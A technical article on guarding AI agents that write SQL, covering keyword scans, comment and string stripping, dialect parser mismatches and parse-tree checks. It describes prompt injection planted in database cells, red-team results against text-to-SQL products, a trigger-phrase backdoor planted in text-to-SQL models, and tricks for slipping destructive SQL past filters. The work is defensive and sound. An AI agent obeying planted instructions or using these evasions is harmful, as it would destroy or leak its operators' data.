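# Static Detection of Dangerous SQL in Queries Written by AI Agents

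## What can go wrong when an agent writes the SQL?

SQL (Structured Query Language) is the language that programs use to fetch and change data in a relational database, which stores data in tables of rows and named columns. For decades people wrote SQL by hand or inside programs that they tested before release. AI agents now write it too. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a program that runs database queries, and use each result to choose its next step. Someone types a question in English, the model writes a query, and software sends it to the database, often without anyone reading it first.

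As a safeguard, a static check examines the text of a query before the database runs it, and either passes the query on or refuses it. Deciding what to refuse takes some understanding of what SQL can do and of SQL injection, an older attack on databases that has returned in a new form with agents.

### A shop database and its statements

Take a small shop that keeps three tables:

```
orders     (order_id, customer_id, year, amount, note)
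customers  (customer_id, name, email)
staff      (staff_id, name, password_hash)
```

The `password_hash` column holds a scrambled form of each employee's password, which a thief can try to crack at leisure. The shop lets its agent read `orders` and `customers`, but the agent is not allowed to access `staff` or change anything.

| Kind of statement | Keywords | On the shop database |
|---|---|---|
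| Reading | SELECT | `SELECT name FROM customers` lists the customers |
| Changing rows | INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year = 2019` removes that year's orders |
| Changing tables | CREATE, ALTER, DROP, TRUNCATE | `DROP TABLE orders` removes the table and everything in it |
| Changing permissions | GRANT, REVOKE | `GRANT SELECT ON staff TO agent` opens the staff table to the agent |

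Vendors classify these statements differently. HCL Software's *Categories of SQL Statements* puts permissions in a separate class, while Oracle's *Types of SQL Statements* lists GRANT and REVOKE as "data definition" statements, along with DROP and TRUNCATE. A rule that forbids data definition therefore covers GRANT under Oracle's classification but not under HCL Software's. The classes are also a poor guide to harm. A DELETE with no WHERE condition empties `orders` just as TRUNCATE does, yet HCL Software classes DELETE as "data manipulation", the same class as reading data.

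Turning a question into a SQL query is called text-to-SQL. In an example from the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. The model has to match "how many" to a count and "in 2023" to a condition on the right column.

A program puts the user's question into a prompt, usually with a description of the tables, and the model replies with SQL. The program extracts the SQL from the reply and passes it to a driver, the library that sends queries to the database and brings rows back. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes this process in LangChain, a framework for building such applications. LangChain asks the model to complete a template, then extracts the query and executes it. The rows then go back to the model, which may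 answer the user or write another query.

### SQL injection and its cure

Security researchers have written about SQL injection since the late 1990s. Suppose the shop's website has a search box for customer names, and its program builds the query by gluing the visitor's text between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[visitor's text]'
```

A visitor who is supposed to type a name such as `Susan` and get one record can instead type `' OR '1'='1` and get everybody's. The first quotation mark in that input closes the string early, so the database treats the rest as part of the condition, not as the data the programmer expected. Since '1' always equals '1', every row matches.

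The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the statement with a placeholder for the value, and the program sends the value separately. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives a Java example that ends in `WHERE user_name = ?`, with a second command to supply the name. The value can no longer change the structure of the statement, so the database treats any quotation marks the visitor types as part of the name. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, explains that this method forces the developer "to define all SQL code first" and to pass in each value later.

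Parameterized queries work, but only where programmers use them, and GitHub notes that some parts of a query, such as table names, cannot be parameters. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls SQL injection rare on websites today. That may be too optimistic, since MITRE's 2025 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses still had it in second place.

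### Why the cure does not carry over

In a parameterised query, a programmer wrote and can vouch for everything except the values, which are bound to placeholders. When an agent is asked which customers spent the most last year, the model writes the whole statement, including the verb, tables, columns and conditions. Parameterisation can't stop it from writing `SELECT name, password_hash FROM staff`, because that statement contains no outside value to bind to a placeholder.

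Dave and colleagues nevertheless list parameterised queries among the countermeasures for text-to-SQL systems, and they are partly right. A program could have the model write placeholders and then bind the names and dates from the user's question as values. That would stop a user from injecting SQL through a quoted name, but it wouldn't stop the model from picking the wrong table.

Developers could also restore the fixed part by giving the agent prewritten queries to choose from. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling data flow between databases and agents, objects that developers would then have to predict all the data that future tasks might need. The objection is fair, because developers who could predict every question would have little need for an agent that writes SQL.

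### Mistakes and planted instructions

An agent can write a harmful query by mistake. Dave and colleagues report 81.67% as the best published test result on BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions with matching queries over 95 databases. The score is the percentage of queries that return the right data, so even the best published system gets nearly one question in five wrong. This is only indirect evidence of danger, because a wrong SELECT usually just puts a wrong number in a report. The greater danger is that an agent with write permission tries to delete the 2019 orders but leaves out the WHERE condition, and BIRD doesn't measure how often that happens.

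The other source is prompt injection, in which an agent reads some text and wrongly follows it as an instruction. According to David C, this happens because a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything so far, and nothing inside it separates the developer's instructions from the material it is supposed to process. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

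The planted text can sit in an ordinary database cell. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* describes an agent that sets out to summarise products, reads a malicious product description and drops the table. In the shop, a customer with no access to the database could type an instruction into the `note` field of an order. Weeks later an analyst makes a routine request for a summary of delivery complaints, the agent reads the note, and its next query reads the `staff` table.

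Sometimes a plain request is enough to produce dangerous SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, describing an earlier study of prompt-to-SQL injection, give the request "Dump all the contents of the users table", which a model can translate into `SELECT * FROM users`. They label it prompt injection, although nothing in the request is hidden. The real fault was that the chatbot's database account had permission to access every table and run any kind of statement.

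An attacker can keep trying different wording to get past a static check, whereas a query that is dangerous by mistake isn't designed to evade it.

### Four dangers

Either source can produce four kinds of harmful query:

- Destructive statements delete or overwrite data, or remove the tables that hold it. `DROP TABLE orders` is the obvious case, and `DELETE FROM orders` with no condition does about as much damage.
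- Stacked statements are two or more statements sent as one query string, as in `SELECT name FROM customers; DROP TABLE orders`. A check that looks only at how the string begins sees a harmless read.
- UNION-based exfiltration uses UNION, which joins the results of two SELECTs into one list, to append rows from a forbidden table to the result of a permitted query. `SELECT name, email FROM customers UNION SELECT name, password_hash FROM staff` returns customers and staff together. It changes nothing, and it is a single statement that begins with SELECT.
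- Calls that reach files or the operating system leave the tables altogether. Many database products include functions or procedures that read and write files on the server, and some can start other programs. Such a call may sit inside an ordinary-looking SELECT.

Some harms fall outside these four. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes legitimate queries that use enough resources to exhaust the server. It also describes leaks that come from combining queries. For example, an attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives. The difference is that person's tax. A check that reads one query at a time cannot detect this kind of leak.

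### What researchers have found since 2022

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported the first tests of real products in *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*. They examined six commercial systems: the Chinese chatbot-building platform Baidu-UNIT; the query-writing tools AI2sql, AIHelperBot, Text2SQL and ToolSKE; and, in a later revision, ChatGPT as of February 2023. They tried to get each system to write SQL that would reveal details of the database such as its user name and version, delete a system database, or keep the server busy for years with a pointless calculation.

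The team used classic SQL injection, but delivered it through a model that translates questions into SQL. Given the question "Which wizard's affiliation is Death Eaters", such a model copies "Death Eaters" into a quoted string in the query. The team replaced the name with a quotation mark followed by SQL, and the models often copied that too. All six systems produced harmful SQL. Five of them only translate questions and don't run the result, so the team ran the output on its own database server, where it worked.

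Baidu-UNIT did execute its queries. Its database was read-only, it withheld results that contained database details, and it stripped suspicious symbols from users' questions, but it did not clean the text inside table cells. The team uploaded a table containing the SQL and recovered the hidden details through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their overload test disabled one server node. Most of the vendors have since addressed the flaws, according to the paper.

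Peng and colleagues give no success rates for these six systems. They adjusted the wording for each product until something worked, so the tests show that an attack was possible but give little indication of how often one would succeed. The 100% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a separate experiment. The team trained four open models (two sizes each of BART and T5) to produce harmful SQL whenever the input contained one of three trigger sentences, by adding 420 poisoned examples to a training set of 7,000 questions. Each model did so in 60 of 60 trials on databases absent from its training, and its accuracy on normal questions fell by at most one percentage point. Peng and colleagues caution that this was a laboratory result, but it shows that harmful SQL can come from a model's supplier as well as from a mistake or a planted instruction.

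Wang and colleagues wrote 350 attacks of 14 types and ran 3,075 tests on six current agents, four open-source and two commercial. The type closest to the shop example plants SQL in table cells or column comments, where the agent reads it and includes it in its next query. On the open-source agent DB-GPT, this succeeded in 24% of attempts with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash as the model, 44% with Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 24% of attempts on Google's BigQuery agent and in none on Databricks.

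Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, so the gap between 24% and 48% is six attacks. "Success" also covers any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply, so a successful attack can be far less serious than the loss of a table. Still, a better model did not eliminate the problem on DB-GPT. The zero at Databricks is encouraging, and in many of the failed hijacking attempts there, the agent cited a policy it had to follow. However, the platform also applied its own access rules during the tests, so the agent's refusals may not fully explain the result.

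### Where the static check sits

If the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, something after the model has to limit what its output can do. David C recommends deterministic safeguards that contain no language model, and a static check can be one. It runs between the model and the database driver, in the program that offers the query tool to the agent. That program is often an MCP server, which makes tools available to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The check examines the finished SQL in the same way whether a mistake or an attacker produced it.

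The database's own permissions will block a query on `staff` if the agent's account isn't allowed to read that table. But Wang and colleagues point out that in many deployments the agent connects through one shared account, which can read far more than most of the people asking questions are allowed to. The static check may then be the only protection against a bad query.

A check can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm by refusing a harmless query, such as a search for orders whose note contains the word "drop". It can also miss a harmful query, as when a check that looks only for DROP allows a DELETE that empties the table. A miss can destroy data, while a team that gets too many false alarms will probably lose patience and switch the check off.

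The rules can be written as a denylist, which blocks only what it names, or as an allowlist, which blocks everything else. If the shop's denylist contains `staff` and somebody later adds a table called `salaries`, the agent can read the new table until somebody updates the list. An allowlist of `orders` and `customers` blocks `salaries` automatically, but it also blocks a harmless `products` table until somebody adds the name.

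David C warns against denylists for prompts, because an attacker can endlessly reword "ignore previous instructions". An attacker has fewer ways to reword SQL, because the database must be able to parse it. Peng and colleagues recommend a SQL denylist of keywords and functions that an application never needs, such as DROP.

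## What does a keyword scan catch, and why remove strings and comments first?

The simplest static check is a keyword scan, which searches the query text for listed words such as DROP or TRUNCATE. A first version can be one line of code that refuses any query containing the letters `DROP`. It stops `DROP TABLE orders` but needs several fixes before anyone could use it.

The first repair is to ignore case, as SQL does for its keywords. Crunchy Data's *Lexical Structure*, a copy of a chapter from the PostgreSQL manual, gives `uPDaTE my_TabLE SeT a = 5` as a valid UPDATE. A search for uppercase keywords misses `drop table orders`, which a model may well write, and `DrOp`, which probably means that somebody is trying to get past the scan. Case folding catches both by converting the query and the listed words to the same case before comparing them.

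The scan now matches too much. Suppose the shop adds an `updated_at` column to `orders`. A search for "update" matches the column name and blocks `SELECT updated_at FROM orders`. Programmers avoid this with a regular expression (regex), a text pattern in which `\b` marks a word boundary, the position between a letter, digit or underscore and anything else. The pattern `\bUPDATE\b` matches only the whole word. It doesn't match `updated_at`, because a "d" follows "update", or `update_status`, because an underscore counts as part of the word.

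### Real rule sets

IBM's gateway for MCP servers, a program that passes an agent's requests on to its tools, has an optional plugin that works this way. Criveti (2025), in *SQL Sanitizer Plugin*, blocks five words by default and ignores case:

```
\bDROP\b  \bTRUNCATE\b  \bALTER\b  \bGRANT\b  \bREVOKE\b
```

The default patterns catch most statements that change tables or permissions, but not CREATE. They also allow INSERT and any DELETE with a condition, so they suit an agent that is allowed to make some writes. For read-only use, RactoGateway, a Python library that can run model-written SQL, has a longer pattern with 14 alternatives, including INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, CREATE, MERGE and CALL.

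Each keyword added to the list brings its own false alarms. RactoGateway's list includes REPLACE, a MySQL statement that overwrites rows. But REPLACE is also a common text function, so the guard blocks harmless queries like `SELECT REPLACE(name, ' ', '-') FROM customers`.

Neither list restricts reading. A team could add `\bstaff\b` to stop the agent from reading the staff table, but this is unreliable for reasons explained below in the discussion of quoted names.

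By default, Criveti's plugin scans every text argument of a tool call, whether or not it is SQL. If the shop's agent can also send email, the plugin would block a message that began "We will drop off your parcel". The example configuration on Glama's *SQL Sanitizer Plugin* page sensibly limits the scan to arguments named `sql`, `query` and `statement`. The same page describes the rules as "simple, safe heuristics (no SQL parsing)" and recommends using other controls as well. TrueFoundry, a company whose gateway looks for the same five words, also warns of false positives in prose and admits that complex obfuscation may get through.

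Both products have an optional test, off by default, for SQL that a program has assembled from pieces, the practice behind classic SQL injection. The test looks for signs such as a plus or a pair of curly brackets. It is of little use on a finished query from an agent, because any assembly has already happened and leaves no trace, and a plus sign in the SQL itself is usually just arithmetic.

### DELETE without WHERE

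Some dangerous queries differ from safe ones only in what they lack. A DELETE with no WHERE clause is one example. An UPDATE with none is another, because it overwrites values in every row, as JetBrains' *Delete or update statement without where clauses* explains. Criveti's plugin tests for a DELETE of this kind in two steps:

1. Search for the word DELETE, then whitespace, then the word FROM. In regex notation this is `\bDELETE\b\s+\bFROM\b`, where `\s+` means one or more spaces, tabs or line breaks.
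2. If the search succeeds, search the whole text for the word WHERE, and block the query if there isn't one.

The test for UPDATE is the same, except that the first step accepts any word after UPDATE. In January 2026, the database company PlanetScale announced a similar rule and a ban on TRUNCATE for its MCP server, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Destructive-query protection*.

This rule works well for catching honest mistakes, but it is much weaker against anything deliberate. Criveti's version accepts a WHERE anywhere in the text, even inside a quoted string or in a different part of the query from the DELETE. It also accepts a condition that every row meets, just as it accepts `year = 2019`. To do better, the scan would need to match each WHERE to its DELETE, which a text pattern can't do.

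Liquibase, a tool for managing database changes, documents a blunter pattern in *NoDataDmlStatements for SQL Server*: `(?i)delete\s*from`, where `(?i)` means "ignore case". It flags every DELETE FROM, with or without a condition, so a stray WHERE doesn't affect the result. This also makes it useless for an agent whose job includes deleting rows.

### A false alarm and a miss

Even with case folding and word boundaries, the scan goes wrong on ordinary shop data. Here an analyst has asked which customers want their parcels left at reception:

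```
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE note = 'DROP off at desk'
```

The pattern `\bDROP\b` matches, so the scan rejects a harmless query. The word is inside a quoted string, which the database only compares with the contents of the `note` column.

False alarms of this kind can occur in real systems. The MCP server mcaxl lets a model query the database behind Cisco's office phone system. Its list of forbidden words includes CALL, which runs a stored procedure. Its tests, published by Supported Systems, include a search for a setting called "Call Forward-CSS". A scan of the raw text would match the "Call" in the setting's name and reject the search.

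The opposite error involves comments, which are notes that the database ignores. SQL has line comments, which run from `--` to the end of the line, and block comments, which run from `/*` to `*/`. Suppose a team finds that `\bDROP\b` gives too many false alarms and narrows it to `DROP\s+TABLE`. Then this arrives:

```
DROP/* old */TABLE orders
```

The pattern requires whitespace between `DROP` and `TABLE`, so it doesn't match when only a comment separates them, and the scan passes the query. But PostgreSQL treats a comment as whitespace, so it runs the query as `DROP TABLE orders` and removes the table.

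The single-word pattern would have caught this one, but some rules need two words, such as `DELETE FROM`, so the scan should remove comments first. It has to replace each comment with a space, as the database does. If it leaves nothing in the comment's place, the text becomes `DROPTABLE orders`. Then even `\bDROP\b`, which matches the original text, fails because there is no longer a word boundary after `DROP`.

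Criveti's plugin removes comments without putting anything in their place, so a comment between `DROP` and `TABLE` leaves `DROPTABLE`. This wouldn't drop a table, because the plugin forwards the cleaned text to the database, which would return an error on the meaningless word.

Literal stripping is meant to prevent both the false alarm and the miss. The checker copies the query, replaces each quoted string with a placeholder and each comment with a space, and scans the copy. The hard part is finding the strings and comments.

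### Why two regex passes fail

Removing comments with one regex and strings with another fails whichever regex runs first.

Suppose the comments go first, and the query is this:

```
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE note = 'Smith -- old line' AND year = 2023
```

The comment regex finds `--` inside a string and deletes everything from there to the end of the line. The remaining text ends in `note = 'Smith`, with no closing quote and no condition on the year. The database still treats `AND year = 2023` as code, so the scan would miss any forbidden word in the deleted text.

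Taking the strings first fixes that example but breaks this one:

```
DELETE FROM orders   -- don't keep these
WHERE year = 2019    -- that's the old data
```

The string regex matches the apostrophes in "don't" and "that's" as a pair of quotation marks and removes everything between them, including the WHERE clause. The comment regex then removes what is left of the comment, and the scan wrongly reports a DELETE without WHERE. If the second line had contained a DROP, the same removal would have hidden it.

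An earlier version of mcaxl's check used this second order, and according to a note in the code, either order was safe. In April, Malloy (2026) replaced that version in *sql_validator* with a library that splits the query into tokens, the smallest units of SQL. He wrote that the regex version had "worked for everything tested". This is plausible because the published tests include comment marks inside strings but no apostrophe inside a comment, which is the case that breaks the regex version.

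Both failures happen because an apostrophe opens a string only outside a comment, and `--` opens a comment only outside a string. The program therefore has to identify strings and comments together, based on which opening mark comes first in the text.

### One pass with five states

The solution is to read the query once, from left to right, and track which of five states each character is in: code, string, quoted name, line comment or block comment. A quoted name is a table or column name in double quotation marks, and it may contain spaces and punctuation. It needs its own state so that the apostrophe in a name such as `"customer's note"` isn't mistaken for the start of a string.

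The pass starts in the code state and follows these rules:

| Current state | Next characters | Write to the copy | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | `'` | `''` as a placeholder | String |
| Code | `"` | `"` | Quoted name |
| Code | `--` | one space | Line comment |
| Code | `/*` | one space | Block comment |
| String | `''` | nothing | String |
| String | `'` | nothing | Code |
| Quoted name | `""` | `""` | Quoted name |
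| Quoted name | `"` | `"` | Code |
| Line comment | line break | line break | Code |
| Block comment | `*/` | nothing | Code |

The pass copies any other character that is in code or a quoted name, and drops any that is in a string or a comment. Inside a string, it must check for two quotes in a row before checking for one, because a doubled quote stands for an apostrophe in the text.

This query uses all five states:

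```
SELECT note AS "customer's note" -- don't trim
FROM/* all years */orders
WHERE note = 'DROP off at Jo''s desk -- urgent'
```

| Text read | State | Written to the copy |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT note AS` | Code | the same text |
| `"customer's note"` | Quoted name | the same text |
| `-- don't trim` | Line comment | one space |
| `FROM` | Code | the same text |
| `/* all years */` | Block comment | one space |
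| `orders WHERE note =` | Code | the same text |
| `'DROP off at Jo''s desk -- urgent'` | String | `''` |

The finished copy, leaving aside spaces at the ends of lines, is:

```
SELECT note AS "customer's note"
FROM orders
WHERE note = ''
```

The scan finds no forbidden word and allows the query. The apostrophe in "don't" did not start a string because the pass was already inside a comment, and the dashes before "urgent" did not start a comment because the pass was already inside a string.

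The placeholder keeps the words on either side of a removed string apart, as the space does for a removed comment. SQL doesn't need spaces around a string, so `SELECT'x'FROM orders` is valid, and removing the string without a placeholder would leave `SELECTFROM orders`. Any replacement that separates the neighbouring words will work. MemberJunction's *Function StripSQLStringLiterals*, part of a software platform's documentation, describes a stripper that uses a single space. Keeping the line breaks is optional, but it lets an error message show the right line number.

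A single regex can do nearly the same job if it lists strings, quoted names and both kinds of comment as alternatives, because a regex engine also moves from left to right and takes whichever alternative begins first. The trouble came from the separate passes rather than from regexes themselves. However, an ordinary regex can't handle comments inside comments, because it can't count how many are open.

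If the text ends inside a string, a quoted name or a block comment, the checker may have misread it. MemberJunction's function then returns the original text unchanged, so that the scan covers all of it. The tokenizer in pkg.go.dev's *sqlpolicy* (2026), a Go package, returns an error instead, as it does for invalid characters. Refusing such queries seems better for an agent, since an unclosed quotation mark normally makes a query invalid anyway.

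No single way of handling quoted names works for every rule. In PostgreSQL, text in double quotation marks is always a name, so a column called `"drop"` is harmless, but a keyword scan of the copy above would flag it. If the pass also blanked out quoted names, a rule against the word `staff` would miss `"staff"`. One solution is to make several copies for different purposes. pkg.go.dev's *query* (2026), another Go package, makes one copy without comments or string contents for keyword searches, and a second that keeps the strings for rules about their contents.

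Even with the names left in, a text search is an unreliable way to protect a table, because PostgreSQL accepts quoted names with letters written as Unicode code numbers. The manual's example is `U&"d\0061t\+000061"`, which means `data`, but a search for `data` would not find it.

### Each database has its own quotes and comments

The rules in the table are close to standard SQL, but no database follows the standard exactly. The syntax for quotation marks and comments varies by dialect, so a stripper written for one dialect can misread queries in another.

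| Text in the query | How the database reads it | What a wrong reading does |
|---|---|---|
| `'Jo''s desk'` | One string containing an apostrophe | Usually nothing: the stripper finds two strings side by side and removes both |
| `\'` inside a string | PostgreSQL: the string ends here, unless it began with `E'` | Swaps code and string from this point on |
| `$$Jo's desk$$` | PostgreSQL: a string | The apostrophe opens a false string, which can hide code |
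| `[Jo's desk]` | SQL Server: a quoted name | The apostrophe opens a false string, which can hide code |
| `"DROP off"` | PostgreSQL: a name; MySQL: a string | False alarm in MySQL if the stripper keeps it as a name |
| `/* a /* b */ c */` | PostgreSQL and SQL Server: one comment; MySQL: normally ends at the first `*/` | Hides `c` from a scan for MySQL, or exposes it in a scan for the others |
| `--` with no space after it | PostgreSQL: a comment; MySQL: not a comment | Hides the rest of the line from a scan for MySQL |
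| `#` | MySQL: a comment; PostgreSQL: an operator | Hides the rest of the line from a scan for PostgreSQL |
| `/*! ... */` | MySQL: code that it runs | Hides the code |

The backslash rule depends on a setting. PostgreSQL once treated a backslash before a quotation mark as an escape in every string, so that the string continued. Since version 9.1 it has done so by default only in strings that begin with `E`, but an administrator could switch the old behaviour back on. The commit message *Force standard_conforming_strings to always be ON* calls this "potentially a security hazard" if an application assumes the wrong setting. Version 19 removes the choice, according to its draft release notes (PostgreSQL, 2026). Older servers will be in use for years, so a checker still has to find out which setting applies.

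Dollar quoting is PostgreSQL's way of writing strings that contain many apostrophes. The writer can put a tag between the dollar signs, as in `$note$Jo's desk$note$`, and the string then ends only at the same tag, so the pass has to remember the opening tag. Square brackets need a rule for each dialect because they enclose names in SQL Server but index arrays in PostgreSQL.

Nested comments require a counter. The pass adds one at each `/*`, subtracts one at each `*/`, and returns to the code state at zero. Microsoft's *Comment (Transact-SQL)* confirms that SQL Server counts this way, and an example in the current edition shows that a `/*` inside a comment counts even when it is in a quoted string. The five-state pass handles this correctly once it has a counter, because it ignores quotation marks within a comment. Ready-made tools may not handle it correctly. For example, decemberster's JavaScript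 package *sql-strip-comments* correctly leaves comment marks in strings alone but does not support nesting.

The most deceptive item in the table is a comment that the database executes. MySQL's *Comments* explains that MySQL executes whatever stands between `/*!` and `*/`, so that people can use MySQL's own features in a query that other databases can still read. If a version number follows the exclamation mark, only servers of that version or later execute the text. MariaDB, which began as a copy of MySQL, also has its own form, which starts with `/*M!`. In an example from MariaDB, `SELECT 2 /*M! +1 */` returns 2 in MySQL and 3 in MariaDB. Whether a piece of text is a comment therefore depends on the product and sometimes the version, so a tool that strips comments has to take both into account. For agents, it would be simpler to refuse queries that contain these comments, since an ordinary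 question about orders hardly ever needs one.

Removing too much from a query is more serious than removing too little, because the scan then misses code that the database will run, while leftover harmless text may raise a false alarm. MemberJunction's documentation warns about removing too much, and its function leans towards removing too little. A developer can specify which database will run the query. Otherwise, the function removes strings only if their positions are the same in every dialect it supports, and returns the text unchanged if they aren't.

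### Scanning the copy and running the original

The copy with blanked strings shouldn't be run, because a filter like `WHERE note = ''` finds the wrong orders. A copy with only the comments removed may also behave differently from the original, though people are more likely to run it because they assume comments do nothing.

An early version of mcaxl did this, with a comment remover that didn't check whether comment marks were inside strings. A search for the description `'Smith -- old line'` lost everything after the dashes, including the closing quotation mark, which probably caused a database error. Block comment marks caused a worse problem. Removing the apparent comment from `'before /* still in literal */ after'` leaves a valid string with its middle missing, so the phone system would search for the wrong text and return a wrong answer without any error. An internal review rated the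 fault critical.

The fix was to strip only a copy of the query. The validator in Supported Systems' *sql_validator* now returns the original, removing only spaces at either end and the final semicolon, and the tests check that the strings above come through intact. The validator later moved to tokens and still returns the original, but it no longer needs a stripped copy because it can skip strings and comments and compare only keywords with its list. It still rejects `SELECT delete FROM device`, where `delete` would be a column name, because the library classifies each word regardless of its position in the query.

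Criveti's plugin still forwards the cleaned text. The database therefore runs exactly the text that the plugin scanned, which is an advantage because nothing can hide in a comment. But the plugin's two regexes don't recognize strings, just as mcaxl's didn't, so they can break a legitimate search for an order note that contains two dashes. The plugin also removes useful comments, such as the `/*+ ... */` hints that advise MySQL on how to carry out a query.

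Running the original query is better than running the stripped one, as long as the stripper parses the query the same way the database does. If they parse it differently, the database may run something the scan didn't check. This is called a parser mismatch, and the dialect table mostly lists ways to cause one.

Removing strings and comments from a query does not make it safe to run. TrueFoundry's gateway has a "mutate" mode that removes comments and lets the query continue. In that mode, the gateway logs a DROP statement but does not block it, and the company warns customers in its documentation to use the mode with care.

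### Should a checker refuse comments instead?

A checker could instead reject any query that contains a comment. This one rule would cover nested comments, MySQL's executable comments and the disguised `DROP TABLE`.

Rejecting comment markers wherever they appear does more harm than good. *Supabase MCP Server*, by MisterSandFR, lists `--`, `#`, `/*` and `*/` as signs of SQL injection. Applied to a whole query, this list would block a search for a customer at "Flat #4". It also includes a pattern that matches any line with SELECT followed by FROM, which would block nearly every query, so the list makes sense only for checking values before they go into a query. A checker that rejects comments still needs the left-to-right pass to tell a real comment from a `#` in a string.

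Refusing comments also annoys people who like to put a line at the top of a saved query to explain what it does. Datasette, a tool for exploring databases on the web, accepts only queries that begin with certain words, such as SELECT. In October 2022 its owner was experimenting with looser patterns that would let a comment come first (Datasette, 2022).

An agent needs this less. If the checker refuses a query and explains why, the model can rewrite it without the comment, which takes one more attempt. Refusing comments is therefore probably the better policy for SQL written by agents, except for teams that depend on optimizer hints. The checker must still recognise strings and handle the traps involving backslashes, dollar signs and brackets.

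### What stripping hides

Literal stripping assumes that a string is only data. That is usually true, but many databases can also take a string and run it as SQL. In SQL Server, for example:

```
EXECUTE ('DROP TABLE orders')
```

After stripping, the copy reads `EXECUTE ('')`, and a search for DROP finds nothing. A scan of the raw text would have caught it, though that scan also raises false alarms like the one about parcels at the desk. Criveti's plugin leaves strings in place, so it would block this statement because DROP appears inside the quotation marks. RactoGateway's guard would block it because its pattern includes EXECUTE.

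mcaxl's validator ignores the string but refuses the statement anyway, since EXECUTE is on its list too and it accepts only queries that begin with SELECT or WITH. A scan that strips strings has to do something like this, and forbid the commands and functions that run text as SQL. In PostgreSQL, programmers usually write the whole body of a new function as a dollar-quoted string, so stripping can blank out pages of code that the database will run whenever somebody calls the function.

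## How does a parser tell a safe statement from a dangerous one?

A parser applies SQL's grammar to a query and builds an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which every part of the query has a type. A deletion becomes a Delete node, while a column named `delete` becomes a Column node. A check that reads the tree can use these types to tell the two apart, whereas a keyword scan would match the word `delete` in both.

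### From tokens to a tree

The parser starts from tokens. The query about parcels that set off a false alarm in the keyword scan has eight of them:

```
SELECT | order_id | FROM | orders | WHERE | note | = | 'DROP off at desk'
```

It then fits the tokens to the rules of the grammar. A real SQL grammar has hundreds of rules, but two are enough for this query:

```
select     :  SELECT columns FROM table [ WHERE condition ]
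condition  :  value operator value  |  condition AND condition
```

Words in capitals must appear as they stand, and words in lower case are parts to fill in. Square brackets mark an optional part, and the upright bar separates alternatives. The first token is SELECT, so the parser uses the first rule. It takes `order_id` as the columns and `orders` as the table, finds WHERE, and turns to the second rule for the rest. Each rule it uses becomes a node, and the parts become that node's children:

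```
Select
├─ columns
│  └─ Column order_id
├─ from
│  └─ Table orders
└─ where
   └─ Equals
      ├─ Column note
      └─ String 'DROP off at desk'
```

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE year = 2019` gives a smaller tree:

```
Delete
├─ Table orders
└─ where
   └─ Equals
      ├─ Column year
      └─ Number 2019
```

Node names differ between parsers, but the trees have much the same shape. If the tokens fit no rule, the parser reports a syntax error and produces no tree.

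Parsing removes several of the keyword scan's false alarms. The word DROP is now part of a string inside a Select. The text function REPLACE, which RactoGateway's pattern blocks, is a function call inside a Select. `SELECT delete FROM device`, which mcaxl's token check refuses, parses as a Select with one column if the dialect allows `delete` as a column name.

### Comparing a query with a template

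*Using Parse Tree Validation to Prevent SQL Injection Attacks* (Buehrer, Weide and Sivilotti, 2005) describes a different way to use trees against SQL injection. A web application parses each query twice, first with empty slots where the visitor's text would go and then with the text filled in. If the visitor types `Susan`, the two trees have the same shape. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the second tree has an extra OR with a comparison beneath it, and the application refuses the query.

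An attacker who knew the query could retype its ending inside the first input slot and comment out the real ending, which would leave a tree of the right shape. Buehrer and colleagues therefore kept comments in the tree as tokens, so that an unexpected comment would prevent a match.

Their Java version added 1 to 3 milliseconds per query on a 733 MHz web server. With 50 simultaneous users, the average response time rose from 3,552 to 3,679 milliseconds. In an application built for the Ohio Department of Transportation, the Java version stopped every kind of injection they knew of, though they don't say how many attempts there were.

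In *AMNESIA*, also from 2005, Halfond and Orso took the template from the application's source code. Their tool finds each place where the code sends a query, works out every query the code could build there, and stores the results as a diagram of permitted token sequences with gaps for values. When the application runs, the tool splits each query into tokens and rejects it if no path through the diagram matches. They tested the tool on seven web applications, using attacks written by a student who worked for a security company and did not know the method. It stopped all 1,470 attacks and let all 3,500 legitimate requests through.

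A year later, Su and Wassermann gave the first formal definition of this kind of attack in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006). Roughly, a visitor's text must form one complete unit of the grammar, such as a single string or number, and text that closes one unit and begins another is an attack. They too reported no false alarms or missed attacks, with little added running time.

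Perfect scores in security research usually deserve suspicion, and the researchers chose these tests themselves. But a perfect score is more plausible here because a programmer had already written down what each query should be, which made the task easier than it looks.

Nobody has done that for an agent. Buehrer and colleagues noted that if an application lets users type free SQL, there is by definition no injection, because the users are supplying exactly what the programmer asked for. The only such application they could imagine was a website that teaches SQL. Halfond and Orso thought of database administration tools, which they considered acceptable because only trusted people use them, although their method would have flagged those people's queries as attacks. An agent's query tool also accepts free SQL, but the model that writes it may be following an instruction that a customer left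 in the `note` field of an order.

Loosening the template doesn't help. Buehrer and colleagues considered letting a slot hold a whole branch of the parse tree instead of only a single value. But an agent writes the entire query, so the slot has to hold all of it, and `DROP TABLE orders` fits as well as any SELECT.

A program could also learn a template from past queries. Halfond and Orso describe a system by Valeur and colleagues that trained on an application's typical queries and flagged unusual ones. They warn that it can raise many false alarms unless the training set is very good. That problem would be worse with an agent, because people use agents to ask questions that nobody has asked before.

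### Checking against a list of permitted statements

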